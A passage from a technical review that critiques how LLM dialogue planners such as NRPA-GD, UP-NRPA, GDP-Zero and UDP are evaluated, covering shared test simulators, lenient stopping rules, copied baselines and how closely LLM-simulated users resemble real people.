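These planners' scores on ESConv are too close to rank them. The test set has 130 cases, and a planner that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score. DialogXpert reaches 94% on ESConv without training its network, so most of its score comes from the language model and the test.

UP-NRPA's sale-to-list ratio (SL) of 0.91 is more striking, but it comes from the version with GPT-4o-mini, in which the buyer failed to close four of 188 deals. In the rest, the buyer got about 93% of the way to its private target. For the $275 television in the earlier example, it would pay about $198 against a target of $192. The version that closed every deal had an SL of 0.69, which is 56% higher than DialogXpert's. UP-NRPA's abstract correctly reports this as a gain in SL, but its list of contributions reports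 it as a gain in success rate.

Wang and colleagues also report that NRPA-GD, using a language model of only 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, beats ChatGPT and trained planners. In bargaining at level 2, this model closed every deal, with an SL of 0.63. On CIMA, the Italian exercises, it succeeded every time in an average of 1.08 turns. It has no score for ESConv because it couldn't complete the task within the turn limit.

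The CIMA result is hard to take as evidence of good teaching. With GPT-3.5, NRPA-GD's average at level 2 was 1.03 turns, so at least 110 of the 113 simulated students produced the correct translation after a single exchange. The teacher's instructions forbid giving away the answer. A student who didn't know the Italian would rarely translate it correctly after one hint, but a language model that had only been told to forget the Italian might.

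A stronger model can score worse. At level 1, NRPA-GD succeeded in 94.6% of the ESConv cases with GPT-4o-mini but in all of them with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and less capable model. The same model plays both the therapist and the patient, so the lower score may reflect a more demanding patient rather than a worse therapist.

Outside these self-play tests, Wang and colleagues repeated GDP-Zero's comparison of single replies, with ChatGPT as the judge. NRPA-GD's replies beat unplanned ones 69% of the time at level 1 and 77% at level 2, compared with 59% for GDP-Zero. Level 2 took over 17 minutes per reply.

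NRPA-GD's annotators compared only its two levels with each other, so their judgments offer little support for the claim that it beats earlier planners. Three annotators read 50 conversations per task and preferred level 2 overall. They found that in emotional support, level 1 gave more concrete suggestions and level 2 showed more empathy, while in bargaining, level 1 was more reasonable and level 2 was better at closing deals. UP-NRPA's annotators compared it with NRPA-GD and preferred UP-NRPA on both tasks. They also compared UP-NRPA's two levels, and level 2 had no significant advantage in emotional support.

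### Practicing on the test user

NRPA-GD appears to use the same simulated user for search and testing. Wang and colleagues used the same models for the system and the user, took the prompts from DPDP and GDP-Zero, and did not mention a separate model for testing. *UP-NRPA* also describes NRPA-GD as planning with a single user simulator.

Using the same model as the simulated user in both the search and the test inflates success rates, because the search favors replies that get that model to agree. If GPT-3.5 tends to accept an offer after a compliment, the planner finds this in simulation, and the compliment works again in the test. It might fail with another model or a person. Plain prompting doesn't try out replies in simulation first, so the comparison overstates what planning would add with an unfamiliar user.

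The temperature setting could make the overlap almost complete. Deng and colleagues set it to 0 for both speakers, so the same conversation always produces the same next message, and DPDP kept this setting. Wang and colleagues say they kept the temperatures of DPDP and GDP-Zero. If they used a temperature of 0 on DPDP's three tasks, the search could find a successful conversation that would then recur almost word for word in the test. Differences between the search and test prompts would make the match less exact.

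UP-NRPA's planner also receives the test user's own profile and uses it in every conversation it simulates. The experiments use 300 simulated users per task, each with a personality trait and a decision-making style. The planner does not estimate the profile from what the user has said.

Suppose half of all users respond only to evidence and the other half only to emotional appeals. A planner that is given each user's profile can choose the right approach every time. Without the profile, it would choose wrongly for half of the users at first, and some of them would leave before it could adjust. A shop may have this much information about a regular customer, but a charity's chatbot usually has none about the strangers it talks to.

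UP-NRPA benefits most from extra simulated conversations when users resist. In bargaining, raising the number of these conversations at level 1 from five to 20 increased the success rate from 72% to 91%, while in emotional support five were enough for 100%. Search caused the gain in bargaining, but the gain measures how well the planner can prepare for a user when it already has a copy of that user.

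The sellers in UP-NRPA's test also had different instructions from those earlier planners faced. They could question the buyer's claims, stall or refuse, which should make them harder to bargain with. But their prompt also allowed them to change their target price during the conversation. Deng and colleagues' prompt gave the seller a target price without stating that the seller could change it. Comparing UP-NRPA's 0.91 with the older planners' ratios therefore mixes the effects of changing the planner and changing the seller.

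### Ending at the first sign of success

Even a planner that knows nothing about the test user benefits when the evaluator ends a conversation too early. He et al. attribute DPDP's unrealistically short emotional support conversations to the evaluator, which sometimes misjudged the patient's state and ended the treatment too soon. They note a similar fault in PPDPP's tests. These misjudgments also distort the rewards the planners learn from.

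The stopping rule makes such errors more likely to count, because the first positive verdict ends the test as a success, while a wrong "not yet" only adds a turn. Suppose the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing success on any one turn. Over eight turns, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, if the errors are independent. The rule also counts a patient as a success if they feel better after turn two but would feel worse after turn three, because the test ends before turn three.

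In NRPA-GD's emotional support simulations, the simulated patient's label for its own reply can end the conversation. In Wang and colleagues' example of the search, the patient starts by saying that every day is a struggle. Later the therapist asks about relaxation techniques, and the patient replies, "I think just talking about it helps". The model labels this reply "Solved", though a human therapist would probably take it as a reason to keep talking.

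The definition of success also varies from paper to paper. In Deng and colleagues' scoring, ten answers of "feels better" can be enough. *Simulating Before Planning* (He and Liu, 2025) is stricter. It counts "better" as only 0.1 and requires an average above 0.6, so if the other answers are all "better", at least six of the ten must be that the patient's problem is solved or that the patient has accepted the advice.

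With this scoring, more varied patients and a limit of ten turns, PPDPP succeeded in 71% of the ESConv tests and took 7.7 turns on average, compared with 85% and 4.6 turns in its original test. The best planner in He and Liu's test was their own, UDP, which estimates what kind of person the user is from their replies and succeeded in 83% of the tests. ESConv can evidently still be difficult when the patients and the scoring are more demanding.

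Shorter conversations aren't always better, though they score better on the usual measure, average turns (AT). UDP averaged 7.6 turns, compared with 6.8 for TRIP, a planner that asks a language model to infer the user's thoughts. He and Liu explain that UDP comforts patients before it makes suggestions. Annotators found UDP more comforting in 51% of comparisons and TRIP in 3%, although they rated TRIP's suggestions as slightly more useful.

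### Closing a deal at any price

In bargaining, a high success rate takes no skill, since a buyer can always close the deal by paying the asking price. DPDP's search, for example, closed far more deals than its trained network but got worse prices.

An example with invented numbers shows why a planner might settle for a worse price. Half of the sellers accept a firm offer, which gets a ratio of 0.8, and all of them accept a soft offer, which gets 0.3. If failed deals count as zero, the firm buyer has the better average SL, 0.4 against 0.3, but the soft buyer has twice the success rate. A planner whose reward depends on closing the deal will choose the soft offer.

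The reward that Wang and colleagues describe for NRPA-GD does not include the price. Unless their program sets a minimum, a deal at the full price after two turns scores 0.998 and a deal at the buyer's target after four turns scores 0.996, so the search would select the full-price deal. Good prices may still occur, because the buyer's prompt includes the target price and a language model will often generate a request for it without planning.

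With GPT-3.5, the deeper search led to quicker but worse deals. Going from level 1 to level 2 shortened negotiations from 3.1 turns to 2.6 and lowered SL from 0.64 to 0.52. For the television, the average discount would fall from about $53 to $43. Wang and colleagues call this a balance between the three measures, but the buyer would have waited several times as long for each message and paid $10 more. With GPT-4o-mini, however, SL rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64.

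### Why GDP-Zero scores below plain prompting

The published results for GDP-Zero seem to conflict. In Yu and colleagues' tests, its replies were at least as persuasive as plain ChatGPT's. But *UP-NRPA* lists GDP-Zero's success rate on PersuasionForGood as 32.8%, compared with 46.8% for plain prompting.

The 32.8% comes from He and Liu's experiments, in which GPT-4o-mini played both the system and the user, and GPT-3.5 judged each turn with the same threshold of 0.6 and the same limit of ten turns. The users had 80 profiles, which varied in income, personality, decision style and how hard they were to persuade. GDP-Zero succeeded in 32.8% of these conversations and plain prompting in 44.5%. The 46.8% listed in *UP-NRPA* doesn't appear in He and Liu's results and is most likely a copying error. *UP-NRPA* lists it with an average of 8.32 turns, which is He and Liu's figure for another method,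 Proactive, whose success rate was 45.8%.

Even with the correct figure, GDP-Zero trails plain prompting by almost 12 points. He and Liu averaged five runs per method, or about 400 conversations if each run covered all 80 profiles. If those conversations were independent, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. The evidence is weaker than that because the runs reused the same profiles.

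These results don't strictly conflict with the earlier ones, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure a success rate. They compared single replies and asked people how likely they were to donate. A planner can write more persuasive individual messages and still fail to get a commitment within ten turns. GDP-Zero's search doesn't reward speed, and in the trial with crowdworkers it asked for donations later than ChatGPT did. In He and Liu's test, its conversations averaged 9.1 turns, close to the limit.

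Another possible reason is that GDP-Zero planned for the wrong user. Its prompt describes a generic person, while He and Liu's test users had their own circumstances and attitudes. If this explains the result, searching can do worse than not searching when the simulated user doesn't match the real one. He and Liu didn't test this explanation. They also don't list GDP-Zero's search settings, so a short or poorly adapted search could be responsible too.

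Other planners' scores, like GDP-Zero's, depend on who ran the test. In *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested several of the same methods on PersuasionForGood. Their own planner, LDPP, learns its dialogue acts from recorded conversations instead of simulated ones. The table compares success rates from their test and from He and Liu's with those that *UP-NRPA* lists. Proactive and ProCoT ask the language model to choose an act before it replies, and ICL-AIF uses a second model as a coach.

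| Method | LDPP's test | UDP's test | Listed in *UP-NRPA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 46.0% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| Proactive | 4.5% | 45.8% | – |
| ProCoT | 40.0% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| ICL-AIF | 7.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| PPDPP | 74.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GDP-Zero | – | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| LDPP | 79.5% | – | 79.5% |
| UDP | – | 59.8% | 59.8% |

Plain prompting scores about the same in both tests, but Proactive's score rises from very low to average, and PPDPP's falls by 28 points. The last column combines results from the two tests as if they were one. LDPP appears to beat PPDPP by 33 points there, but the gap was only five points when the same researchers tested both. UP-NRPA's 100% on this task comes from another setup.

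Copying baseline scores from earlier papers is common in this field. Five papers published from 2023 to 2026, including those on DPDP, DialogXpert, NRPA-GD and UP-NRPA, give the same 76.92% success rate for plain ChatGPT on ESConv. Reusing the score saves money, but it means that planners running on newer models are compared with results from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

### What would separate the planners again

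The most useful change would be to test planners on unfamiliar simulated users. A different company's model could play the test user, with a profile hidden from the planner. Comparing each planner's results with this user and its usual one would show how much of its score depends on familiarity with the simulated user. He and Liu's test meets some of these conditions. It hides the profiles from the planners, and success rates on ESConv range from 41% to 83%, so the test still shows differences between planners. But GPT-4o-mini plays both sides of the conversation, and UDP was trained on users with the same personality types as the test users.

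Conversations should also continue after the first positive verdict. If success required two positive verdicts in a row, the evaluator that errs on 10% of turns would produce a false success in about 6% of eight-turn conversations instead of 57%. This works only if the errors are independent. An evaluator that consistently classifies politeness as recovery would make the same error twice, so people would need to check a sample of the endings.

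For bargaining, the main result should be the average SL across all negotiations, including failed ones, against sellers with a fixed minimum price. The table should also include a buyer that always accepts the first offer, since it would have a 100% success rate without bargaining at all. For persuasion, the amount donated would distinguish between planners that all get the simulated user to agree to donate.

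Researchers would also need to rerun the older planners with the same models, turn limit and scoring. If the scores stay near 100%, the test sets are too small to tell the planners apart. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 97% from one of 99% takes about 760 conversations per planner, almost six times as many as ESConv's test set has. Each planner should also get the same number of seconds or model requests per reply, because a longer search can keep simulating conversations until one succeeds. In the 17 minutes that NRPA-GD takes at level 2, a planner like DialogXpert could generate and compare many alternatives.

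## How closely does a language model playing the user resemble a person?

Testing a planner on an unfamiliar simulated user would show whether the planner has adapted to one model's behavior. It wouldn't show how well the planner works with people, because models from different companies behave alike in many ways. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that when eight language models judged whether arguments would change someone's mind, they agreed with each other considerably more than with the people who had read the arguments.

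### Three kinds of resemblance

A simulated user's individual replies may read like something a person would write. Its replies over many conversations may vary as real people's do, with the same proportions of eager, bored and hostile users. It may also respond to the system's moves as people do, so that the same moves lead to the same outcomes.

A simulated user can sound human and still be useless for planning. Suppose it ignores the system and answers with a message drawn at random from real charity conversations. Every reply would be human, and the mix of replies would match the population exactly. But a planner would learn nothing from it, because a logical appeal, an emotional appeal and an immediate request would all get the same mix of replies and therefore the same value. Conversely, a simulated user that wrote in stiff, bureaucratic language but donated exactly when the real person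 would is ideal for planning, even though nobody would mistake it for a human, because the search compares acts only by their outcomes.

Planning therefore depends most on whether the same moves produce the same outcomes with a simulated user as with a person. This is also the hardest thing to measure, because it requires real people's reactions to known moves, while checking realism only requires reading the transcripts. When Deng and colleagues' annotators preferred simulated messages to real ones, they were judging naturalness and fit with the role. Social scientists who replace survey participants with language models face the same choice of measures. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some compare the sizes of experimental effects, some compare whole distributions of answers, and others ask people or models to rate realism.

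### Changing someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li's study comes close to measuring outcomes directly. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a delta symbol to replies that changed their view. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had earned a delta and one to the same post that had not. Each model played the person who wrote the post and judged every reply separately. Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 the best and GPT-4o-mini the worst.

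No judge could have scored 100%. An author may have overlooked a good reply or come round only after more discussion, and the models knew nothing about the author beyond the post. Still, GPT-4o-mini's result is a concern because researchers often use it as the simulated user. He and Liu used it for all their simulated donors, and Zhang and colleagues used it as the simulated user in their tests of MA²P. (Both gave the model a description of the person it was playing, which may help.)

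The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, and GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. The prompt's framing mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the author's reaction as an outsider instead of role-playing the author, its acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20%, while its accuracy barely changed. GDP-Zero's evaluator answers as the user, while the judge in Deng and colleagues' protocol assesses the conversation from outside. This difference alone could lead them to disagree about the same conversation.

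Some of the errors concern the acts that a persuasion planner chooses among. Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded people 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of this gap is uncertain. People were also more likely to accept a reply that introduced new content, while the models were more likely to accept one that stayed close to the original post. Longer replies and replies with links, which were the strongest cues, did better with both.

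A delta records one verdict, whereas *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs throughout a conversation. GPT-5 argued with paid participants about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Moore and colleagues grouped 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. For 44 of them, the ratings hardly changed. The other 40 people's ratings shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back.

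Language models with an ordinary role-play prompt behaved differently. Moore and colleagues tried a "naive" persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the statement was true or that it was false. This moved the simulated users 0.076 further on a scale from 0 to 1 than GPT-5's actual arguments did. The simulated users were also easier to move in one direction than the other. One, whose prompt also listed related beliefs, started almost certain that felons should not regain the vote and ended at 0.93 in favor. When it started at 0.99 in favor, arguments against didn't move it at all.

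People may sometimes be easier to persuade than simulated users. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that persuasion succeeded most often when people acted on their own preferences instead of ones the researchers had assigned. People acting on their own preferences tolerated, and may have been swayed by, a lot of information that wasn't tailored to what they didn't know. A simulated user with a fixed profile is closer to a participant with assigned preferences, so it could make persuasion look harder than it is.

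### Conceding a price

Researchers can compare bargaining outcomes in dollars. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so any price in between would benefit both. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

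| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

People split the difference between the buyer's and seller's prices, but two of the models conceded all of it when playing the seller. Several models also often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A planner playing the buyer against such a seller could get an excellent sale-to-list ratio without bargaining well.

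Making the simulated sellers bargain harder may not be enough, because the models' prices depended heavily on details of the prompt. Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which the buyer had a strong alternative and no time pressure. o4-mini's median price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, when the prompt described the house and its neighborhood, and $225,000 when it didn't. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

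Language models can reach similar results to people but behave differently along the way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people and language models play the same bargaining games. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), both groups created a similar total gain from trade, but the models made cautious proposals that the other players usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. *Strategic Tradeoffs* adds that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness, and that someone who looked only at the outcomes might conclude that some of the models could substitute for human negotiators.

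A planner that tests moves on a model would not learn these rules. In a negotiation from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), the buyer, GPT-4o-mini, offered $350, and the seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, countered with $375. The buyer then offered less than $350. Most human sellers would probably take this as an insult or a sign of bad faith, but the simulated seller still made a deal.

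### Accepting help

For emotional support, the evidence is mostly the opinions of people who know real clients. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts found a simulated client too agreeable, too shallow in its topics and too grammatical. Counselors who practiced with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them fairly realistic, but said they mainly resembled people who were already motivated to change. The counselors wanted more resistance and ambivalence.

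A model told to resist advice can resist more than a real person would. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novice counselors talked to simulated patients that had been instructed to resist advice. Some welcomed the challenge, but one felt that the patient was stuck in a loop of polite refusal and said that most real people just lie.

Either fault would harm a planner by making the values of different acts more similar. Every act gets a high value if the patient improves whatever the supporter does, and a low value if the patient refuses everything. Noise in the evaluator's scores then has more influence on which act the search picks.

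### Asking for a refund

The largest direct comparison comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 paid participants and 31 simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The table shows how people's messages differed from GPT-4o's.

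| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers tended to leave out details and complain when something went wrong. Simulated customers supplied their order numbers at once and, after an error, politely suggested another way. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A simulator that sees only text also can't react to whether a reply took one second or 36, which matters for search.

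Zhou and colleagues found that a model used as the evaluator gave similarly generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's length, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

A simulator with an unrealistic style can still get the outcomes roughly right. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, whereas separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. But when Zhou and colleagues compared how often the agent succeeded at each level of difficulty, GPT-4o's average error was 0.096, not much above the 0.081 between groups of people. This result may not carry over to persuasion. A customer already wants the refund, so success depends largely on whether the agent follows the rules and updates the database correctly. In persuasion,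 the outcome is the user's decision, so an overly agreeable simulated user changes it directly.

An accurate average can also hide large errors on individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks from τ-bench so that the agent's success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers. It averaged 45% with participants in the United States. But on tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39% of people. Part of this difference is chance, because each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

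The gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 12 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A planner developed against one such simulator could work better for some groups than for others, and its developers would see only the average success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76%.

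### Describing the user in more detail

GDP-Zero simulates a user with no specified identity. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this general user simulation and distinguishes it from simulating a type of person, a named character, or one individual based on their own messages and documents. Most attempts to improve planners' simulated users have added types of people.

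TRIP, a planner from 2024, trains with varied simulated users, which gives it practice with people who need different approaches. According to He and Liu, its 20 personas combine the "Big Five" personality traits with four decision-making styles. The simulated users also use resisting strategies, so they don't simply go along with the system. Ma and colleagues, who built this type of simulator for comparison, say the instruction added for this purpose discourages agreement without grounds. He and Liu object that the personas are the same for every task, so they may have little to do with the decision at hand.

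UDP, a dialogue planner, uses personas written for each task. A potential donor, for example, may be well-off or short of money, compassionate or dismissive, rational or emotional, and easy or hard to persuade. UDP estimates the persona with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided here by the conversation so far. A second component, which borrows from a mathematical model of a random path with a fixed start and end (a Brownian bridge), predicts how the user would react to different acts. UDP then chooses an act based on the conversation, the estimated persona and the predicted reactions. As training progresses, UDP trains more on the personas it handles poorly.

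The personas change the results. PPDPP, the planner without search, succeeded with 83% of the compassionate donors but only 35% of the dismissive ones. He and Liu had three annotators compare 120 conversations with the simulated users' profiles. The annotators found the behavior consistent with the profile 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the trait. So the model can play a recognizably dismissive person, but the check doesn't show whether real dismissive people respond to an emotional appeal as the model does.

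This check is also lenient, because an annotator who has read the profile can find signs of it in almost any conversation. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) instead recovered nine features, such as resistance and openness about personal matters, from the simulated user's messages alone, then compared them with the profile. GPT-5, given the profile in its prompt, scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

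More detailed instructions can make a simulator worse. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some of the model's habits became more human, but across 50 tasks the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in outcomes rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Tracking what the user believes

A simulated user's persona usually stays fixed, while a real person's views change during the conversation. Cog-Sim, the simulated user that Ma and colleagues built to train their planner, tracks the user's changing beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. It first classifies each message from the system as an attempt to influence the user, a request for information, or a social remark. Only an attempt to influence can change the beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model proposes the change, and fixed rules limit it according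 to how the simulated user tends to process arguments. Cog-Sim then updates the emotions and writes the reply.

This design suits planning because the program can save the simulated user's state and try several messages from the same point. Ma and colleagues report that stronger interventions produced larger changes, and that evaluators found Cog-Sim more natural than prompted simulators. The first result confirms that the rules work as intended, and the second concerns realism. Neither result shows whether the changes match those in a person in size or direction.

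Moore and colleagues had people's belief ratings to compare with their simulator's. The simulator stores the user's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, a user who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention spans also becomes more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims and matches each claim to the beliefs it supports. The network updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

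GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated this simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for an ordinary prompted model's. But when Moore and colleagues tested how well the simulators predicted people's final beliefs on one topic, the Bayesian network did only slightly better than the prompted model, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. Predicting a person's final beliefs from those of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an average error of 0.151.

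A simulator that predicts someone better than another human does is less impressive than it sounds, because a cautious guess near the average will usually beat a randomly chosen person, who has their own quirks. GPT-5 was also the only persuader that people met in this test, so the errors give little evidence about whether the simulator would rank two different approaches correctly.

### Learning from real users' messages

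Prompted simulators may be too cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) argues that a model trained to be a perfect assistant remains orderly and helpful when it plays the user. The paper introduces UserLM-8b, a simulator trained to write the human side of conversations instead.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training produces simulated users with the same mix of behavior as real ones in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations between real users and chatbots, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and gave feedback, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The gap score measures how differently real and simulated users are spread across these groups, with 0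 meaning no difference. The table shows this score beside the overall similarity score from the customer-service study.

| Simulator | Gap, coding | Gap, writing | Similarity, customer service (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 0.03 | 0.02 | 92.7 |
| Best general-purpose model | 0.25 | 0.47 | 76.0 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.35 | 0.41 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.25 | 0.53 | 46.9 |

The two small trained simulators rival or beat the best general-purpose models in variety, though UserLM-8b has an advantage because its training data overlap with the test. They do much worse in customer service, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following complex role instructions. A planner's simulated user needs both variety and the ability to follow such instructions, because it has to behave like a person while keeping to a particular budget or problem.

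Mehri and colleagues also found that two simulators that behaved differently resembled real users more closely in combination than either did alone. A planner could do the same by drawing its simulated users from several models, which would take little more computation than using one.

For emotional support, Heo and colleagues trained a simulator on 8,868 Reddit conversations, keeping the short, rude and rambling messages that other collections often remove. A separate part of the network takes the nine features as input and adjusts the model's behavior for the whole conversation. The simulator scored 0.55 on the test of recovering the features. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared it with three earlier simulators and preferred it in 62% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the earlier simulator and the criterion. They judged how natural, authentic and psychologically plausible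 the messages were, so the evidence again concerns realism.

The trial of writing assistants by Suh and colleagues is the best evidence that training a simulator on human messages helps with outcomes. Practice with a trained simulator measurably improved the assistants' results with real people, while practice with a prompted one gave no measurable benefit. The trial covered writing help rather than persuasion, but it did measure whether what a system learned in simulation still worked on humans.

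### Is it enough to rank the moves correctly?

A planner doesn't need accurate values, because it only has to pick the best act. Suppose that the true chances of a donation are 10% after a logical appeal, 35% after an emotional one and 20% after an immediate request, and that the simulated user makes each look 40 points higher. The emotional appeal still wins. More generally, if

$$V_{\text{sim}} = \alpha + \beta\,V_{\text{real}} \quad \text{with } \beta > 0$$

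then the best act in the simulation is also the best in reality. On this view, simulated users can be far too generous and still be useful, as long as they are equally generous about everything.

The argument holds for a search with unlimited time, but a generous simulated user can change which acts a short search tries. In the earlier worked example, the first two tries of the logical appeal returned 0.1 and −0.1, so the search moved on to the emotion appeal, which was better. If a generous user adds 0.3 to every result, the logical appeal's average after two tries is 0.3 instead of 0. Its score is then 0.54, higher than the untried emotion appeal's 0.42, so the search tries the logical appeal a third time. Inflated results make the first acts tried look good compared with acts that still have their starting value. A developer could correct for this by raising the starting value too.

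A simulator can also rank individual conversations correctly and still lead the planner to choose the wrong act, because the search averages over conversations. Suppose one act leaves every user with a willingness of 0.5, while another leaves half the users at 0.9 and half at 0, for an average of 0.45. The first act is better. Now suppose the simulated user understates moderate interest, so that 0.5 becomes 0.3, but gets 0.9 and 0 right. The three reactions are still in the correct order, but the averages are now 0.3 and 0.45, so the planner picks the second act.

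The evidence on whether simulated users rank persuaders as people would is mixed. Moore and colleagues had five leading models and a naive persuader, which repeats a statement, argue with three kinds of simulated user. The naive persuader came second out of six with the ordinary prompted user, first with one whose prompt also described the links between beliefs, and last with the Bayesian network. They didn't test the naive persuader on people, but it would be surprising if it persuaded them better than all five models did.

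Heo and colleagues compared seven models that provide emotional support. With cooperative simulated users, all seven showed similarly high support skills. With simulated users trained on Reddit, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed. Two clinical psychology students confirmed the drop on 60 conversations and rated the models' suggestions 1.6 points lower on a five-point scale. Testing with cooperative users had hidden real differences between the models, which is a problem for a planner that has to find the better of two acts.

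These are rankings of whole systems, while a planner ranks acts at one moment in a conversation. The ChangeMyView data come closer to that. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility were the most successful with both people and models, at 57% and 66%, which supports the ranking defence for the strongest moves. But purely emotional replies did worst with the models, while replies that relied on credibility alone did worst with people. Only about 13 replies relied on credibility alone, so the human order at the bottom is uncertain. Personas also have some support. Zhou and colleagues cite *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with human evaluations of AI assistants.

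### Does planning again after each reply correct the errors?

GDP-Zero searches again after every real reply, so it can correct mistakes about the state of the conversation, but not about how people respond. If the simulated user gives in whenever the system repeats a request, each new search will recommend repeating it, however often the real user has said no. The real replies do become part of the prompt, though, and a good model may infer from them that this person is stubborn, an inference that UDP makes in a separate step.

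The negotiation experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that replanning only partly makes up for the differences between a simulated user and a person. Their system simulated the rest of the negotiation afresh at every turn, but its gain against people was only about a quarter of its gain against a copy of its own network. The networks of 2017 were much worse at imitating people than today's models, so the gap may now be smaller. GDP-Zero's trial doesn't show whether it is, because its lead in people's stated likelihood of donating could have been due to chance.

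Replanning also helps least at the start, when the planner has seen few real replies and relies almost entirely on its simulated user. In the conversations Moore and colleagues recorded, the people who changed their minds did so mostly early on. A bad opening could therefore do more harm than a later mistake, and if the user leaves after it, the planner gets no reply to learn from.

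## What does a planner learn to exploit in a simulated user?

A planner compares many predictions about the user and acts on the most favorable one. Prediction errors therefore do more harm than in an ordinary forecast, because the act that looks best is often the one whose value the simulation overstates most. Training can make the problem worse, since a trained planner keeps doing whatever worked on the simulated user.

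### Why the winning act looks better than it is

Suppose all seven of GDP-Zero's acts are equally good, and the search estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. Some estimates will be too high and some too low, but the planner picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of seven averages 1.35 standard deviations, so the winner's estimate is too high by about

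$$1.35 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

On GDP-Zero's scale, this is more than half the distance between a neutral reaction (0) and a positive one (0.5).

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that we should expect this disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest one favors positive errors. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, give figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. If each option is one standard error better than the next, the average excess is 0.54 standard errors, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If the gaps are three standard errors, the excess is 0.07, and the best option is almost always chosen.

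More simulation reduces this kind of error. Averaging 16 independent results reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.05, which would cut the overstatement from 0.27 to about 0.07. MCTS also returns to the acts that look best, so it soon retests an act that had a lucky first result. NRPA-GD, which keeps its single best simulated conversation, lacks this protection.

A simulated user's consistent errors are different. The estimate for an act $a$ has three parts:

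$$\hat{V}(a) = V(a) + b(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

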